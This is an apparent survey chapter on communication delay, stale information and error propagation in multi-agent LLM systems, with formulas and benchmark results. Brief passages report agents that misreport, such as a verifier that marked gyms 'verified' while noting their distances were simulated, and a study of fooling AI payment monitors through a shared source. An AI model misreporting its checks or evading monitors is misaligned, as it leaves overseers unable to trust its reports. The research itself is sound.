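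In Silo-Bench, which Yang and colleagues also cite, the input data never change, although an agent's message can become outdated if the sender later corrects it. The most common error was submitting an answer too early, which can happen without any outdated data. This is still a coordination error, like declaring a road clear before every drone has reported. Ordinary software could prevent it by rejecting answers until every necessary report has arrived, but that would not help the agent that had all the numbers and wrongly answered 619.

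To measure how much of MAST's misalignment comes from stale reads, researchers would need to record which version of each fact an agent had read and which was current when it acted. A stale read caused the failure if the versions differed and the change affected the result. If the versions matched, the agent had current information and something else caused the failure.

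## How much harm delay does by itself

Testing the effect of delay requires a situation that changes before anyone can act on an accurate message, which the discussion tasks in the last section did not have. Theory gives exact results for two simple cases, a stream of reports to one receiver and a group of agents that average their values. Experiments cover more complex cases, where the same delay can ruin one task and leave another unaffected.

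### Why frequent reports can make information older

An agent that wants fresh information might ask for reports as often as possible. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser showed in 2012 that this can backfire. They studied a source that sends reports to a receiver, which processes them in order of arrival. The gaps between reports and the processing times both vary at random. Let μ be the number of reports the receiver can process per unit of time, and let the load, ρ, be the share of this capacity that the reports take up. Then

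average age = (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

The 1 is the time needed to process a report, 1/ρ reflects the wait for the source to send a new one, and the last term comes from queueing. With μ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Load, ρ | Wait for a new report | Queueing | Average age | Average delay of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.01 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
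| 0.9 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 |

Information is freshest at a load of about 0.53, when the receiver is idle nearly half the time. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025) contrasts this with keeping the receiver almost fully busy, which delivers the most reports, and sending hardly any reports, which minimises the delay of each one. A designer who considered only message delay would therefore choose the first row of the table, where the information is oldest.

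If an LLM agent takes 12 seconds on average to process a report, and reports arrive every two minutes on average, its information is 132 seconds old on average. If reports arrive every 13.3 seconds instead, the average age is 123 seconds. The average age is lowest, at 42 seconds, when reports arrive about every 23 seconds.

*The Age of Information* (2016) extends the formula to several sources that share a queue, where each report may also wait behind reports from other sources. If ten drones report equally often to one LLM agent, each must average more than two minutes between reports to avoid overloading it. In this model, the agent's information about each drone is then more than two minutes old on average.

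A receiver can avoid much of the queueing by taking the newest report first. According to *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (2015), this brings the average age down to its lower bound when reports arrive very often. The agent in the first section that received a message every ten seconds and took twelve to process each one fell steadily further behind. If it finished its current report, skipped to the newest and discarded the rest, its information would average 22 seconds old and never be more than 32 seconds old. Discarding a report is safe only if a newer one replaces it, as happens with reports of a drone's position. A report of a fallen tree does not replace an earlier one about water under the bridge, so the agent would need to process both.

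A designer who knows exactly how old a piece of information is cannot tell from that alone how wrong it is. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, distinguish stable systems from unstable ones. In a stable system, such as a heated room whose temperature tends to return to normal, the error of an old reading grows for a while and then levels off. In an unstable system, such as a ladder starting to fall, the error grows exponentially. If the ladder's tilt doubles every second, an error of one degree becomes eight degrees in three seconds.

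### How delay can stop a group from agreeing

Delay has a different effect when agents continually adjust to one another. Drones may need to settle on a common altitude, for example. In the averaging method that Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, describe, each agent i moves its value xᵢ towards those of its neighbours j:

rate of change of xᵢ = sum of (xⱼ − xᵢ) over all neighbours j

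If messages are instant and links connect the whole group, directly or through other agents, all the values approach the average of the starting values.

Now suppose North is at 110 metres and Middle at 100, and both respond to what their height difference was some time ago. When they meet at 105 metres, their information still shows North above Middle, so North keeps descending and Middle keeps climbing. They pass each other and later have to turn back. If the delay is short, the overshoots shrink and the drones settle, but if it is long, the overshoots grow.

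Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray found the exact limit in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). If all links work in both directions and have the same delay, τ, the agents agree only if

τ < π/(2λ)

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's graph Laplacian. This matrix has each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal, and its other entries are −1 for linked pairs of agents and 0 for unlinked pairs. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which one pattern of disagreement would shrink if there were no delay. The pattern that shrinks fastest is the first to overshoot, so the largest eigenvalue sets the limit on delay. The second-smallest eigenvalue is the rate of the slowest pattern, which determines how long the group takes to agree.

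In a fully connected group, λ equals the number of agents. The limit is therefore about 0.31 time units for five agents and 0.16 for ten. The next table compares three networks of ten agents.

| Network | Links | Rate of agreement without delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, each agent linked to two others | 10 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Star, every agent linked to one centre | 9 | 1 | 0.16 |
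| Fully connected | 45 | 10 | 0.16 |

Extra links speed up agreement but can make the group less tolerant of delay. The star network has the fewest links but tolerates as little delay as the fully connected group, because the agent at its centre responds to nine neighbours at once.

Agents can tolerate more delay if they adjust more slowly. If ten fully connected agents each move at a tenth of the normal rate, the limit rises from 0.16 to 1.6, but they take ten times as long to agree when there is no delay. Not every averaging method has this limit. *Dynamic Consensus for Mobile Networks* (Spanos, Olfati-Saber and Murray, 2005) presents one that tolerates delays of any length, even if they differ between links.

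### Six communication faults, tested separately

Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, tested six communication faults one at a time, each at eleven levels of severity. In their simulation, four robots do three tasks on a grid of 20 by 20 squares:

- In navigation, a coordinator sends each robot three destinations in turn.
- In perception, each robot observes part of the grid, and the robots merge their views into a map of 30 objects.
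- In search, a coordinator sends the robots to different zones to look for 20 hidden targets.

The table shows how the robots performed when they shared everything and each fault was at its worst. The perception score combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that the robots report. The navigation figure for conflicting sensors follows from the average loss Bansal and Gangwani give.

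| Fault | Destinations reached | Perception score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 95.8 |
| Latency of 500 milliseconds | 65.8% | 95.8 |
| Unsynchronized updates, up to 10 steps apart | 52.2% | 95.8 |
| Conflicting sensors, 40% of observations corrupted | about 49% | 14.0 |
| Packet loss, 80% of messages | 10.0% | 95.8 |
| Bandwidth collapse, no capacity left | 3.6% | 95.8 |
| Stale memory, no refresh for 20 steps | 2.5% | 14.0 |
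| No messages by design | 3.6% | 95.8 |

Latency did the least damage to navigation, though it still kept the robots from reaching about a third of their destinations. In Zou and colleagues' test of Waggle, losing a tenth of the messages also did more harm than delivering them up to two rounds late. But the faults compared were not equally severe. Bansal and Gangwani equate the half-second latency with only 10 to 15 decision steps, and a longer one could have done far more harm.

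Unsynchronized updates did more damage than latency, although they put the robots only 0 to 10 steps behind. Unequal delays may therefore be worse than a longer delay shared by all robots, but the two faults may also differ in other ways in the simulation.

Stale memory cut the perception score to 14.0, well below the 95.8 of robots that never communicated, but the age of the data was probably not the cause. Latency left the score unchanged, and stale memory gave the same score whether the robots went 4 steps or 20 without a refresh. A map gets exactly 14.0 if it marks all 400 squares as occupied when only 30 are, so the simulated fault apparently filled the map with false objects. The robots could not remove them because they merged their views by keeping the highest value reported for each square. The result is therefore better evidence against that merging rule than against late information.

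The search task gives more credible evidence of harm. The robots found 26.8% of the targets with good communication and 20.7% when they wandered at random without messages. With stale memory, they found only about 9%.

Bansal and Gangwani found that compressing messages to an eighth of their size, or sending them only when they contained enough information, made no difference to navigation. Their method, ResilientComm, sends every message twice and gives older messages less weight. If 80% of transmissions are lost, the chance of losing both copies is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With 80% loss, the robots reached 21.9% of their destinations instead of 10.0%, and with 40% loss they reached 86.1% instead of 55.0%. With unsynchronized updates, sending twice raised the share of destinations reached from 52.2% to 69.7%. Weighting by age had no effect in perception, because the merging rule ignores weights.

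Duplicates helped less when losses came in bursts that could destroy both copies. At 40% loss, they raised the figure only from 58.3% to 68.3%. Duplicates also need twice the capacity. When Bansal and Gangwani allowed only the normal capacity, ResilientComm had to cut every message in half, and the robots reached just 34.2% of their destinations even when no message was lost. The simulation also leaves out congestion. On a real link already more than half full, doubling the traffic would create a queue that never clears.

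### Deadlines that pass while a model thinks

Delay comes from the inference window as well as from communication. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from the inference window. It used a simulated phone with messages, email, a calendar and other apps, in which the clock keeps running while a model writes its next action. In one time-sensitive task, an agent must ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Software checks whether the agent takes each required action close enough to the right time.

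These tasks have a single main agent, so poor coordination cannot explain the failures. In an "instant" mode, where thinking took no simulated time, success on the same tasks rose from 8.1% to 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and from 0.0% to 34.4% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

More reasoning helped GPT-5 with ordinary tasks that required a long series of actions but hurt it when there was a deadline:

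| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Ordinary tasks | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

This trade-off does not hold for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better on time-sensitive tasks with extended thinking (8.5%) than without it, perhaps because it wrote more at each step but needed fewer steps.

Delay explains only part of the failures. GPT-5 failed almost two-thirds of the time-sensitive tasks even when its thinking took no time. Some of these tasks require several actions within a short period, but the software let an agent take only one at a time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

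### A game that does not wait

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with several agents in *ROAR*, a shooting game that advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds, whether or not the models have chosen an action. In its cooperative level, four agents have five minutes to collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. Each agent sees only its own view and cannot send messages. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. The table compares team scores, from 0 to 1, in this real-time game with those in a turn-based version that waits for every agent to act.

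| Agent | Typical response time | Turn-based | 250 ms steps | 40 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | under 0.001 s | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Gemini was by far the best player when the game paused for models to answer. But in real time, it did worse than two weaker models that answered faster, and the simple program beat every model.

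These models differ in more than speed, so Wang and colleagues also added artificial delay to one of them, Qwen 3.5 27B. The scores below are averages over all four levels of the game with 250-millisecond steps.

| Added delay | Average score | Steps with an action | Shots that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 74% | 27% |
| 0.25 s | 0.29 | 49% | 25% |
| 1 s | 0.18 | 20% | 14% |
| 3 s | 0.12 | 8% | 7% |

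Delay clearly caused the decline in two ways. The agents acted on old observations, and they acted less often because an agent stands still until its next action is ready. A designer could reduce the second problem by letting an agent keep walking while it computes its next action. The share of shots that hit is better evidence of harm from old observations, since it counts only the shots an agent fired. That share fell by about three-quarters, probably because targets had moved by the time the agents fired.

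A three-second delay does more harm in combat than in slower tasks such as cooking. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, real-time play with 40-millisecond steps cut the success rate in ROAR's cooperative level from 70% to 5%. In TeamCraft, where agents build things in Minecraft, the rate fell only from 45% to 40%, and in the kitchen simulation TDW-Cook it stayed at 55%.

Under central control, with one copy of Gemini directing all four agents, the team did better in turn-based play, but the typical response time rose from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. Most of this benefit disappeared with 250-millisecond steps, and little or none remained with 40-millisecond steps. Memory and several rounds of reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini, raising its response time to 5.9 seconds. They still helped the much faster Qwen 3.5 9B with 250-millisecond steps, increasing its score from 0.00 to 0.05.

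### When a late message is worse than none

If an agent knows how old a report is and how quickly the world changes, a late report can't make its decisions worse on average, apart from the time spent reading it, because the agent can always ignore it. The harm comes from treating an old report as current.

Suppose that each minute the valley road has a 2% chance of flooding if it is open and an 18% chance of clearing if it is flooded. The road is then open 90% of the time, so a planner without reports can be right that often by always assuming it is open. The table shows how often a planner is right if it believes a report of a given age.

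| Age of the report | Chance that the report still holds | Chance that a flooded road is still flooded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% | 82% |
| 3 minutes | 91% | 56% |
| 4 minutes | 89% | 47% |
| 10 minutes | 84% | 20% |

From the fourth minute, a planner that acts on every report does worse than one that receives none. Letting warnings expire fixes this. After four minutes, the road has more likely than not cleared, so a planner that then goes back to assuming it is open never drops below 90%. If driving into a flood is much worse than taking a detour, the planner should act on old warnings for longer.

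The comparison also depends on how well the agent would do without the message. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, robots without messages reached only 3.6% of their destinations, so stale memory could hardly lower that figure. In the search task, robots wandering at random still found a fifth of the targets, so stale memory could reduce their success much more.

Even accurate new information can do harm if it takes time to process. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini depth measurements and sound as well as its usual images and text. In the turn-based cooperative level, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.85. With 250-millisecond steps, its score rose only from 0.13 to 0.14, which is well within the margin of error, while its typical response time increased from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds.

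### What faster models would change

A faster model helps most when processing is the bottleneck. In the queue with μ = 1 and a load of 0.9, doubling the receiver's speed without sending more reports cuts the average age from 10.2 to 1.8. At a load of 0.1, the same change cuts it only from 11.0 to 10.5, because most of the age comes from waiting for the next report. A faster model also would not have shortened the eleven minutes before South learned of the fallen tree.

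The benefit also depends on what else speeds up. In the earlier example, five agents each change a shared file every ten minutes on average, and a sixth that thinks for two minutes has a 63% chance of missing a change. If all six become ten times faster, the sixth thinks for twelve seconds, but the others now change the file once a minute each, and the chance is still 63%. Faster models therefore don't reduce stale reads when the agents make most of the changes and use the time they save to do more work.

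Physical events such as falling trees and rising rivers don't speed up as models do, so a fast enough model can keep up with them. Qwen 3.5 27B, which typically answers in 0.2 seconds, kept 86% of its turn-based score in ROAR's cooperative level when steps lasted 250 milliseconds, and about half when they lasted 40 milliseconds.

Training can also improve small, fast models without slowing them down. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B, which answers in less than a tenth of a second, on ROAR's single-player level. With 250-millisecond steps, its score on that level rose from 0 to 0.14, and its response time hardly changed. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should answer routine questions quickly and reason at length only when a problem requires it.

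## How one agent's wrong belief spreads through a group

When an agent trusts an old report and passes it on, other agents may build on it until the whole group believes something false. Suppose South relies on an old map and tells a planner that the valley road is open. The planner writes a route along the road, and Middle reads the route and lists the road as "in use". A fourth agent then finds the road in South's message, the route and Middle's list, with no sign that all three come from the same old map.

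In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs in which LLM agents exchanged several rounds of messages. Problems with correcting errors and reaching a decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had read each other's answers, and some groups suppressed a minority's correct answer.

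### From a false claim to a false consensus

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads through a group of agents. For each agent i and message round t, Xᵢ(t) is 1 if the agent has adopted the claim and 0 if it has not. An agent adopts the claim by stating it or by drawing a conclusion that depends on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it does not count.

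The probability that agent i has adopted the claim is sᵢ(t). The average of these probabilities, S(t), is the share of the group expected to hold the falsehood. The group has reached false consensus if S(t) rises above a chosen threshold, τ, and stays there for a set number of rounds. From one round to the next, each agent's probability changes as follows:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

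The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one sender who believes the claim convinces a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that a believer stops believing it. The first term accounts for agents that keep the belief, and the second for agents that newly adopt it.

Suppose five agents all read each other's messages, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads messages from one believer has a 37% chance of adopting the claim, and an agent that reads messages from four has an 84% chance. If one agent starts with the falsehood, the expected share of believers rises from 20% to 49%, 78% and 92% over three rounds. If false consensus means that at least 75% of agents believe the claim for two rounds in a row, the group reaches it in the third round. The formula gives each repetition a new chance to persuade, even if all the repetitions trace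 back to one agent, so it assumes that agents mistakenly count the same report more than once.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition, βρ > δ, for a small error to grow at first. ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the size of the largest eigenvalue of its table of links. It is 4 for five fully connected agents and 2 for a star of five. For a one-way chain it is 0, because no message returns to an earlier agent. The condition therefore predicts no growth in a chain, but in their own test of a chain, 92% of the agents ended up infected, so it is a poor guide for groups whose messages travel in only one direction.

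The values of β and δ above come from tests in which five agents passed on a random codeword for five rounds. A codeword has no meaning, so these tests measure how readily agents copy text but provide little evidence of what they believe. When fitted to logs of actual false claims, the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

### Why reused context locks an error in

Xie and colleagues tested this on real groups of three or four LLM agents, built with six common frameworks. They gave one agent in each group an outdated notice about a data source's move. In five frameworks every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth, an average of 89% did. Having a reviewer in the group did not reliably stop the notice from spreading.

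These figures probably overstate how easily ordinary errors spread, because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which models learn to obey. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final output in 47% of runs for one combination of framework and task, and almost never for the others. When they presented the claim as company policy, it reached the final output in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The agents seem to have responded to the claim's apparent authority, since the evidence for it was no better.

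An accepted error is hard to remove because agents reuse each other's work. A wrong assumption may enter the plan, then the code that follows the plan, and then the tests for that code. A later correction contradicts the plan, code and tests, which all agree with one another. Xie and colleagues call this resistance consensus inertia. They measured it by counting the rounds that contained the falsehood before someone corrected it. The count was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A later correction leaves more rounds in which the falsehood can appear, so the rising count does not show that late corrections are less likely to work.

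*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by replanning or trying again, but no response completely removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it excludes groups that corrected an error and then succeeded. A language model classified the runs. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. People have not yet checked the model's other judgments.

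### Five chances to catch one error

If each agent in a chain checks what it receives independently, a longer chain is more likely to catch an error, so a designer might expect a long chain to be safe. For example, if five agents inherit an error in turn and each has an independent 30% chance of catching it, the error survives all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten agents, the probability falls to about 3%.

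Agents that run the same model are unlikely to catch errors independently. Suppose the model can't recognise half of all errors, and each agent has a 60% chance of catching any of the others. Each agent still catches 30% of errors on average, but the chain catches far fewer than it would if the checks were independent. In the extreme case, all the agents catch exactly the same errors, so every check after the first is useless.

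| Agents in the chain | Independent checks | Half the errors invisible to the model | Identical checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% survive | 70% survive | 70% survive |
| 2 | 49% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% | 70% |

Wang and colleagues express the general point as a formula:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

In the third column, the second agent misses 83% of the errors that the first agent missed, but only 70% of all errors. To find out how much a second check helps, a designer should therefore test it on the errors that the first check missed.

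Using different models does not help if they all consult the same source. If five agents check the valley road against the 9:50 map, all five will conclude that it is open. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Luca Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors used a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

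An agent may also have the evidence it needs and fail to use it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

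### When a second path helps

Messages can also go wrong between two agents that are both right. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran groups of LLM agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as online shopping, office work and software repair. Their software deliberately lost, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. They compared three arrangements:

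- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent decides.
- Hierarchical: a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the evidence and decides.
- Flat: the sequential chain, plus a direct link that takes the worker's evidence to the final agent.

When messages were faulty, flat groups succeeded in 53.0% of runs, sequential groups in 3.3% and hierarchical groups in 3.2%. Replacing the language model made much less difference than adding the link.

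The size of this gap depends on where the faults occurred. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main test affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, which is the step the direct link bypasses. Flat groups succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than sequential ones when that evidence was lost. The difference was less than one point when the request to the worker or the worker's own observation was lost, because the worker then had nothing correct to send by either route. The scoring was also strict enough that one run with the right answer counted as a failure because its evidence was incomplete.

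Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal that anything was wrong. The rate varied greatly with the kind of fault.

| Fault | Failures without an immediate signal |
|---|---|
| Evidence with parts missing | 76.2% |
| Evidence with altered meaning | 26.3% |
| Old evidence sent again | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

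The software detects a missing message because the work stops, but a message that is readable but incomplete looks normal, so the next agent carries on. The direct link hardly reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs in a matched comparison. Because the link prevented so many other failures, silent ones made up more than half of those that remained in flat groups.

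These results seem to conflict with the case for central checking. Kim and colleagues found fewer factual errors in groups with an orchestrator, which can stop a worker's mistake before the other workers read it. Xie and colleagues report a similar pattern in two star-shaped frameworks. A falsehood that started with the central agent infected the whole group, while one that started with a worker led to infection rates of only 10% and 16%. These low rates may not show that the central agent caught the error. If they are shares of a group of four, a single infected worker would make the rate 25%, so the worker must often have failed to adopt the falsehood or never had a turn.

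The conflict mostly disappears once we separate errors that start in an agent from those that start in a message. Zhou and colleagues damaged messages after the worker had produced its evidence, so the direct link carried an undamaged copy. Xie and colleagues started with an agent that was wrong, so a second link from that agent would carry the same falsehood, and links to more agents would spread it further.

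A designer can therefore treat evidence and conclusions differently. Agents should send original observations by more than one route, labelled so the receiver can recognise copies. Conclusions should be checked before other agents build on them. The flat arrangement comes close to this, since the final agent gets both the verifier's judgment and the worker's evidence, but the researchers did not test it with a mistaken worker.

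### Blocking false claims on the way

Xie and colleagues propose software that checks every message before it reaches the next agent. It keeps a lineage graph, a network that records each claim, where it came from and which other claims support or contradict it. The software works in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. It accepts a claim that follows from them, rejects one that contradicts them and treats any other as uncertain.
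3. It deals with uncertain claims according to its setting. The fastest setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced one verifies those from central agents, and the strict one verifies them all.
4. It returns rejected claims to the sender with the contrary evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts, it leaves out any claim that still fails.

The next table compares these settings with a simpler defence in which each agent reviews its own messages. The costs are averages for runs that produced a usable output without the falsehood.

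| Defence | Outputs free of the falsehood | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The averages include plain false claims, which seldom spread anyway. For disguised claims alone, the fastest setting kept about 86% of outputs clean, but only 58% in the worst combination of framework and disguise. Blocking was essential, because when the software identified false claims but let them through, only 3% of outputs were clean, about the same as with no defence.

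The software checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but many real groups will not have a reliable one. The design could also reject true reports when the world changes. Suppose the software has confirmed that the valley road is open, and North then reports the fallen tree. Because this report contradicts a confirmed claim, the rules as described would send it back to North for correction.

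### Recording sources and looking again

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether a record of a claim's provenance (where it came from and what supports it) stops the claim from changing as agents pass it on. They used statements that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each statement went through five LLM agents, which had to write a short "verified" summary without any new evidence. In half the tests, the agents also received the claim's source, evidence, history and whether anything supported it.

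| Chain of five agents | Meaning unchanged, text only | Meaning unchanged, with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

When statements passed through a chain of five different models without provenance, 21% ended up contradicting the original and 29% gained extra details. The last agent in such a chain can't determine what the first one claimed.

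The provenance record kept the unsupported claims from changing, but nearly all of them still reached the end of the chain, so the record helps only if the last reader checks it and acts on it. The claims may have stayed unchanged partly because the record had a separate field for the claim that an agent could copy. The experiment used small models and did not test the parts of the record separately.

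A claim can also cite a source that doesn't support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between having a citation, citing a relevant source, and citing a source that supports the claim. A source may even contradict the claim, and an agent may omit evidence it should have cited.

An agent can return to the source and work out the claim again instead of trusting the record. Zhou and colleagues tested software that checks whether the evidence in a message is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Forwarding a second copy of altered evidence would only repeat the error. On a set of tasks from the website Reddit, the software raised the success rate with altered evidence from 33.3% to 77.8%, matching the rate without faults.

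Fetching again works only if the new evidence arrives undamaged. In a smaller test, sequential groups failed all 18 runs when the software altered their first delivery of evidence, but succeeded in all 18 when they could fetch it again. When the software altered the new delivery too, they failed every time. Agents that check first fetch evidence only when something looks wrong, so in runs without faults, sequential groups made about 15% fewer web requests than they would have by fetching every time.

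Requesting a report again cannot correct an error at its source. If a drone's software mistakes a tree on the road for a shadow, a second request returns the same mistake. To correct it, another drone or a different program has to check the road.

### Expiry and retraction

An expiry time limits how long agents may rely on a claim without a new observation. Suppose entries on the drones' maps last ten minutes. South's entry for the valley road dates from 9:50, so it expires at 10:00. At 10:03, before North's message arrives at 10:06, South would tell the ambulance driver that the state of the road is unknown. However, true entries expire too, and a drone then has to take time to look again.

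A claim's lifetime must start at the original observation. If North and Middle repeat an old claim to each other every five minutes and give it a new timestamp each time, it will never expire. Waggle prevents this by requiring relayed messages to have a shorter lifetime.

Retraction withdraws a claim before it expires. Deleting only the claim can leave behind conclusions that agents drew from it. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) studies this problem in knowledge graphs, networks of linked facts that agents extract from documents. After one retraction, deleting only the facts that came directly from the withdrawn material reduced the share of contaminated queries from 32.2% to 28.0%. In another case the share stayed at 36.8%, because the contamination was in the links and summaries that agents had derived from those facts.

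Deleting everything that depends on a withdrawn claim can delete conclusions that other evidence still supports. Suppose a planner recommends the mountain road because a tree blocks the valley road, and water also covers the valley road's bridge. If North withdraws its report of the tree, the recommendation is still right because of the water. Software can avoid deleting it by storing each reason for a conclusion separately and deleting the conclusion only when no reason is left. *Keep Your Receipts* recommends that an agent record the support for each item, which the paper calls a receipt, in the same step that creates the item. Wang and colleagues also propose that an agent's memory store each observation's time and the conclusions that depend on that observation, but they have not tested the idea.

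After an LLM agent receives a retraction, the original claim and any reasoning based on it stay in its context window, and the model may go on using both. To prevent this, software could remove the affected text or restart the agent from its remaining evidence.

A retraction must reach every agent that holds the claim, including those that heard it second-hand. Each agent can keep a list of the agents it told and send them the retraction, which they can forward in the same way. This takes time, and any of these messages may be lost. If the claim carries an expiry time, an agent that never receives the retraction can still drop the claim when it expires.

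## Isolated groups and help that arrives in small parts

A group can also fail because some of its agents lose contact and the others send too little help too late. Suppose South has orders to drag a branch off a road behind the ridge, where it has no radio contact. At 10:05 the river pushes more wood onto the road, and moving the pile now takes four drones pulling together. South can't report this, so it keeps pulling as planned until its battery runs out at 10:20.

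Silence is normal behind the ridge, so nobody looks for South until it fails to return. The planner's latest report still describes a single branch, so the planner sends one drone to help. When the planner hears nothing, it sends another, and it keeps sending one every ten minutes. Four drones arriving together could have cleared the road, but each drone can pull for only twenty minutes, so there are never more than two at the pile and it doesn't move, however many the planner sends.

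### Two leaders after one broken link

Isolation is especially dangerous when both sides of a broken link keep making decisions for the whole group, a condition engineers call split-brain. Google's *Managing Critical State* gives the example of a service that keeps its users' files on pairs of servers and must avoid writing to both servers in a pair at once. If each server takes charge when it stops receiving messages from the other, a broken cable between them puts both in charge. Users may then change the two copies in different ways, and someone has to decide later which changes to keep. The servers also cannot easily determine what has happened, because, as *Managing Critical State* notes, an apparent break may be a slow network, the loss of only some messages or a fault in one direction.

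Majority voting prevents the group from electing two leaders at once. An agent may lead only if more than half the group votes for it, and no agent may vote for two leaders at the same time. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two leaders can't both win a majority. If five drones are split three and two, only the three can elect a leader. The number of votes required, called the quorum, must be based on the whole group, including members who are out of contact. If each side counted only the drones it could reach, both sides could elect a leader.

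Redisson's *What Is Split-Brain in Distributed Systems?* explains why engineers prefer groups with an odd number of members. A group of four needs three votes for a majority, so it can lose only one member, the same as a group of three. It can also split into two pairs, neither of which has enough votes.

The smaller side must stop making decisions for the group, even if it has better information. This is the loss of availability that the CAP theorem predicts. If South is alone behind the ridge and sees water covering the road, it is not allowed to redirect the ambulance, even though North and Middle still have the road marked as dry. A designer can reduce this problem by requiring a majority for orders but not for observations. South could then tell a passing driver about the water and let the driver decide. If all three drones lose contact with each other, the group has no leader until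 two of them reconnect.

### Permissions that expire

Electing a new leader does not notify the old one. If South was directing the ambulance and then flew behind the ridge, North and Middle can elect Middle to take over, but South has no way to find out.

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless its holder renews it. Suppose South's lease lasts 60 seconds and South needs a majority to renew it. If South loses contact with the majority, it must stop giving orders within 60 seconds. Middle waits slightly longer than 60 seconds before taking over, in case their clocks differ. Neither side needs a message from the other, because each can tell from its own clock when the lease has ended.

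A lease works only if its holder stops using the resource by the time the lease expires. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* describes a program that obtains the sole right to use a resource and then pauses. The lock manager treats the program as dead and gives the right to another program. When the first program resumes, it continues where it stopped, so both programs use the resource at the same time.

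An LLM agent can make this mistake without pausing. If it begins to think 40 seconds into a 60-second lease and takes 40 seconds, it gives its order 20 seconds after the lease expires. Ordinary software could renew the lease while the model thinks, but an active lease would then show only that the software was running, and the model could be stuck.

Fencing tokens protect against late orders. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and its holder puts that number on every order. If South had number 7 and Middle has number 8, the ambulance rejects South's orders once it has received an order from Middle. Until then, it would still accept a late order from South. The receiver must also be able to check the numbers, so the method cannot stop two drones from pulling the same branch in opposite directions.

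### Why two halves can be weaker than the whole

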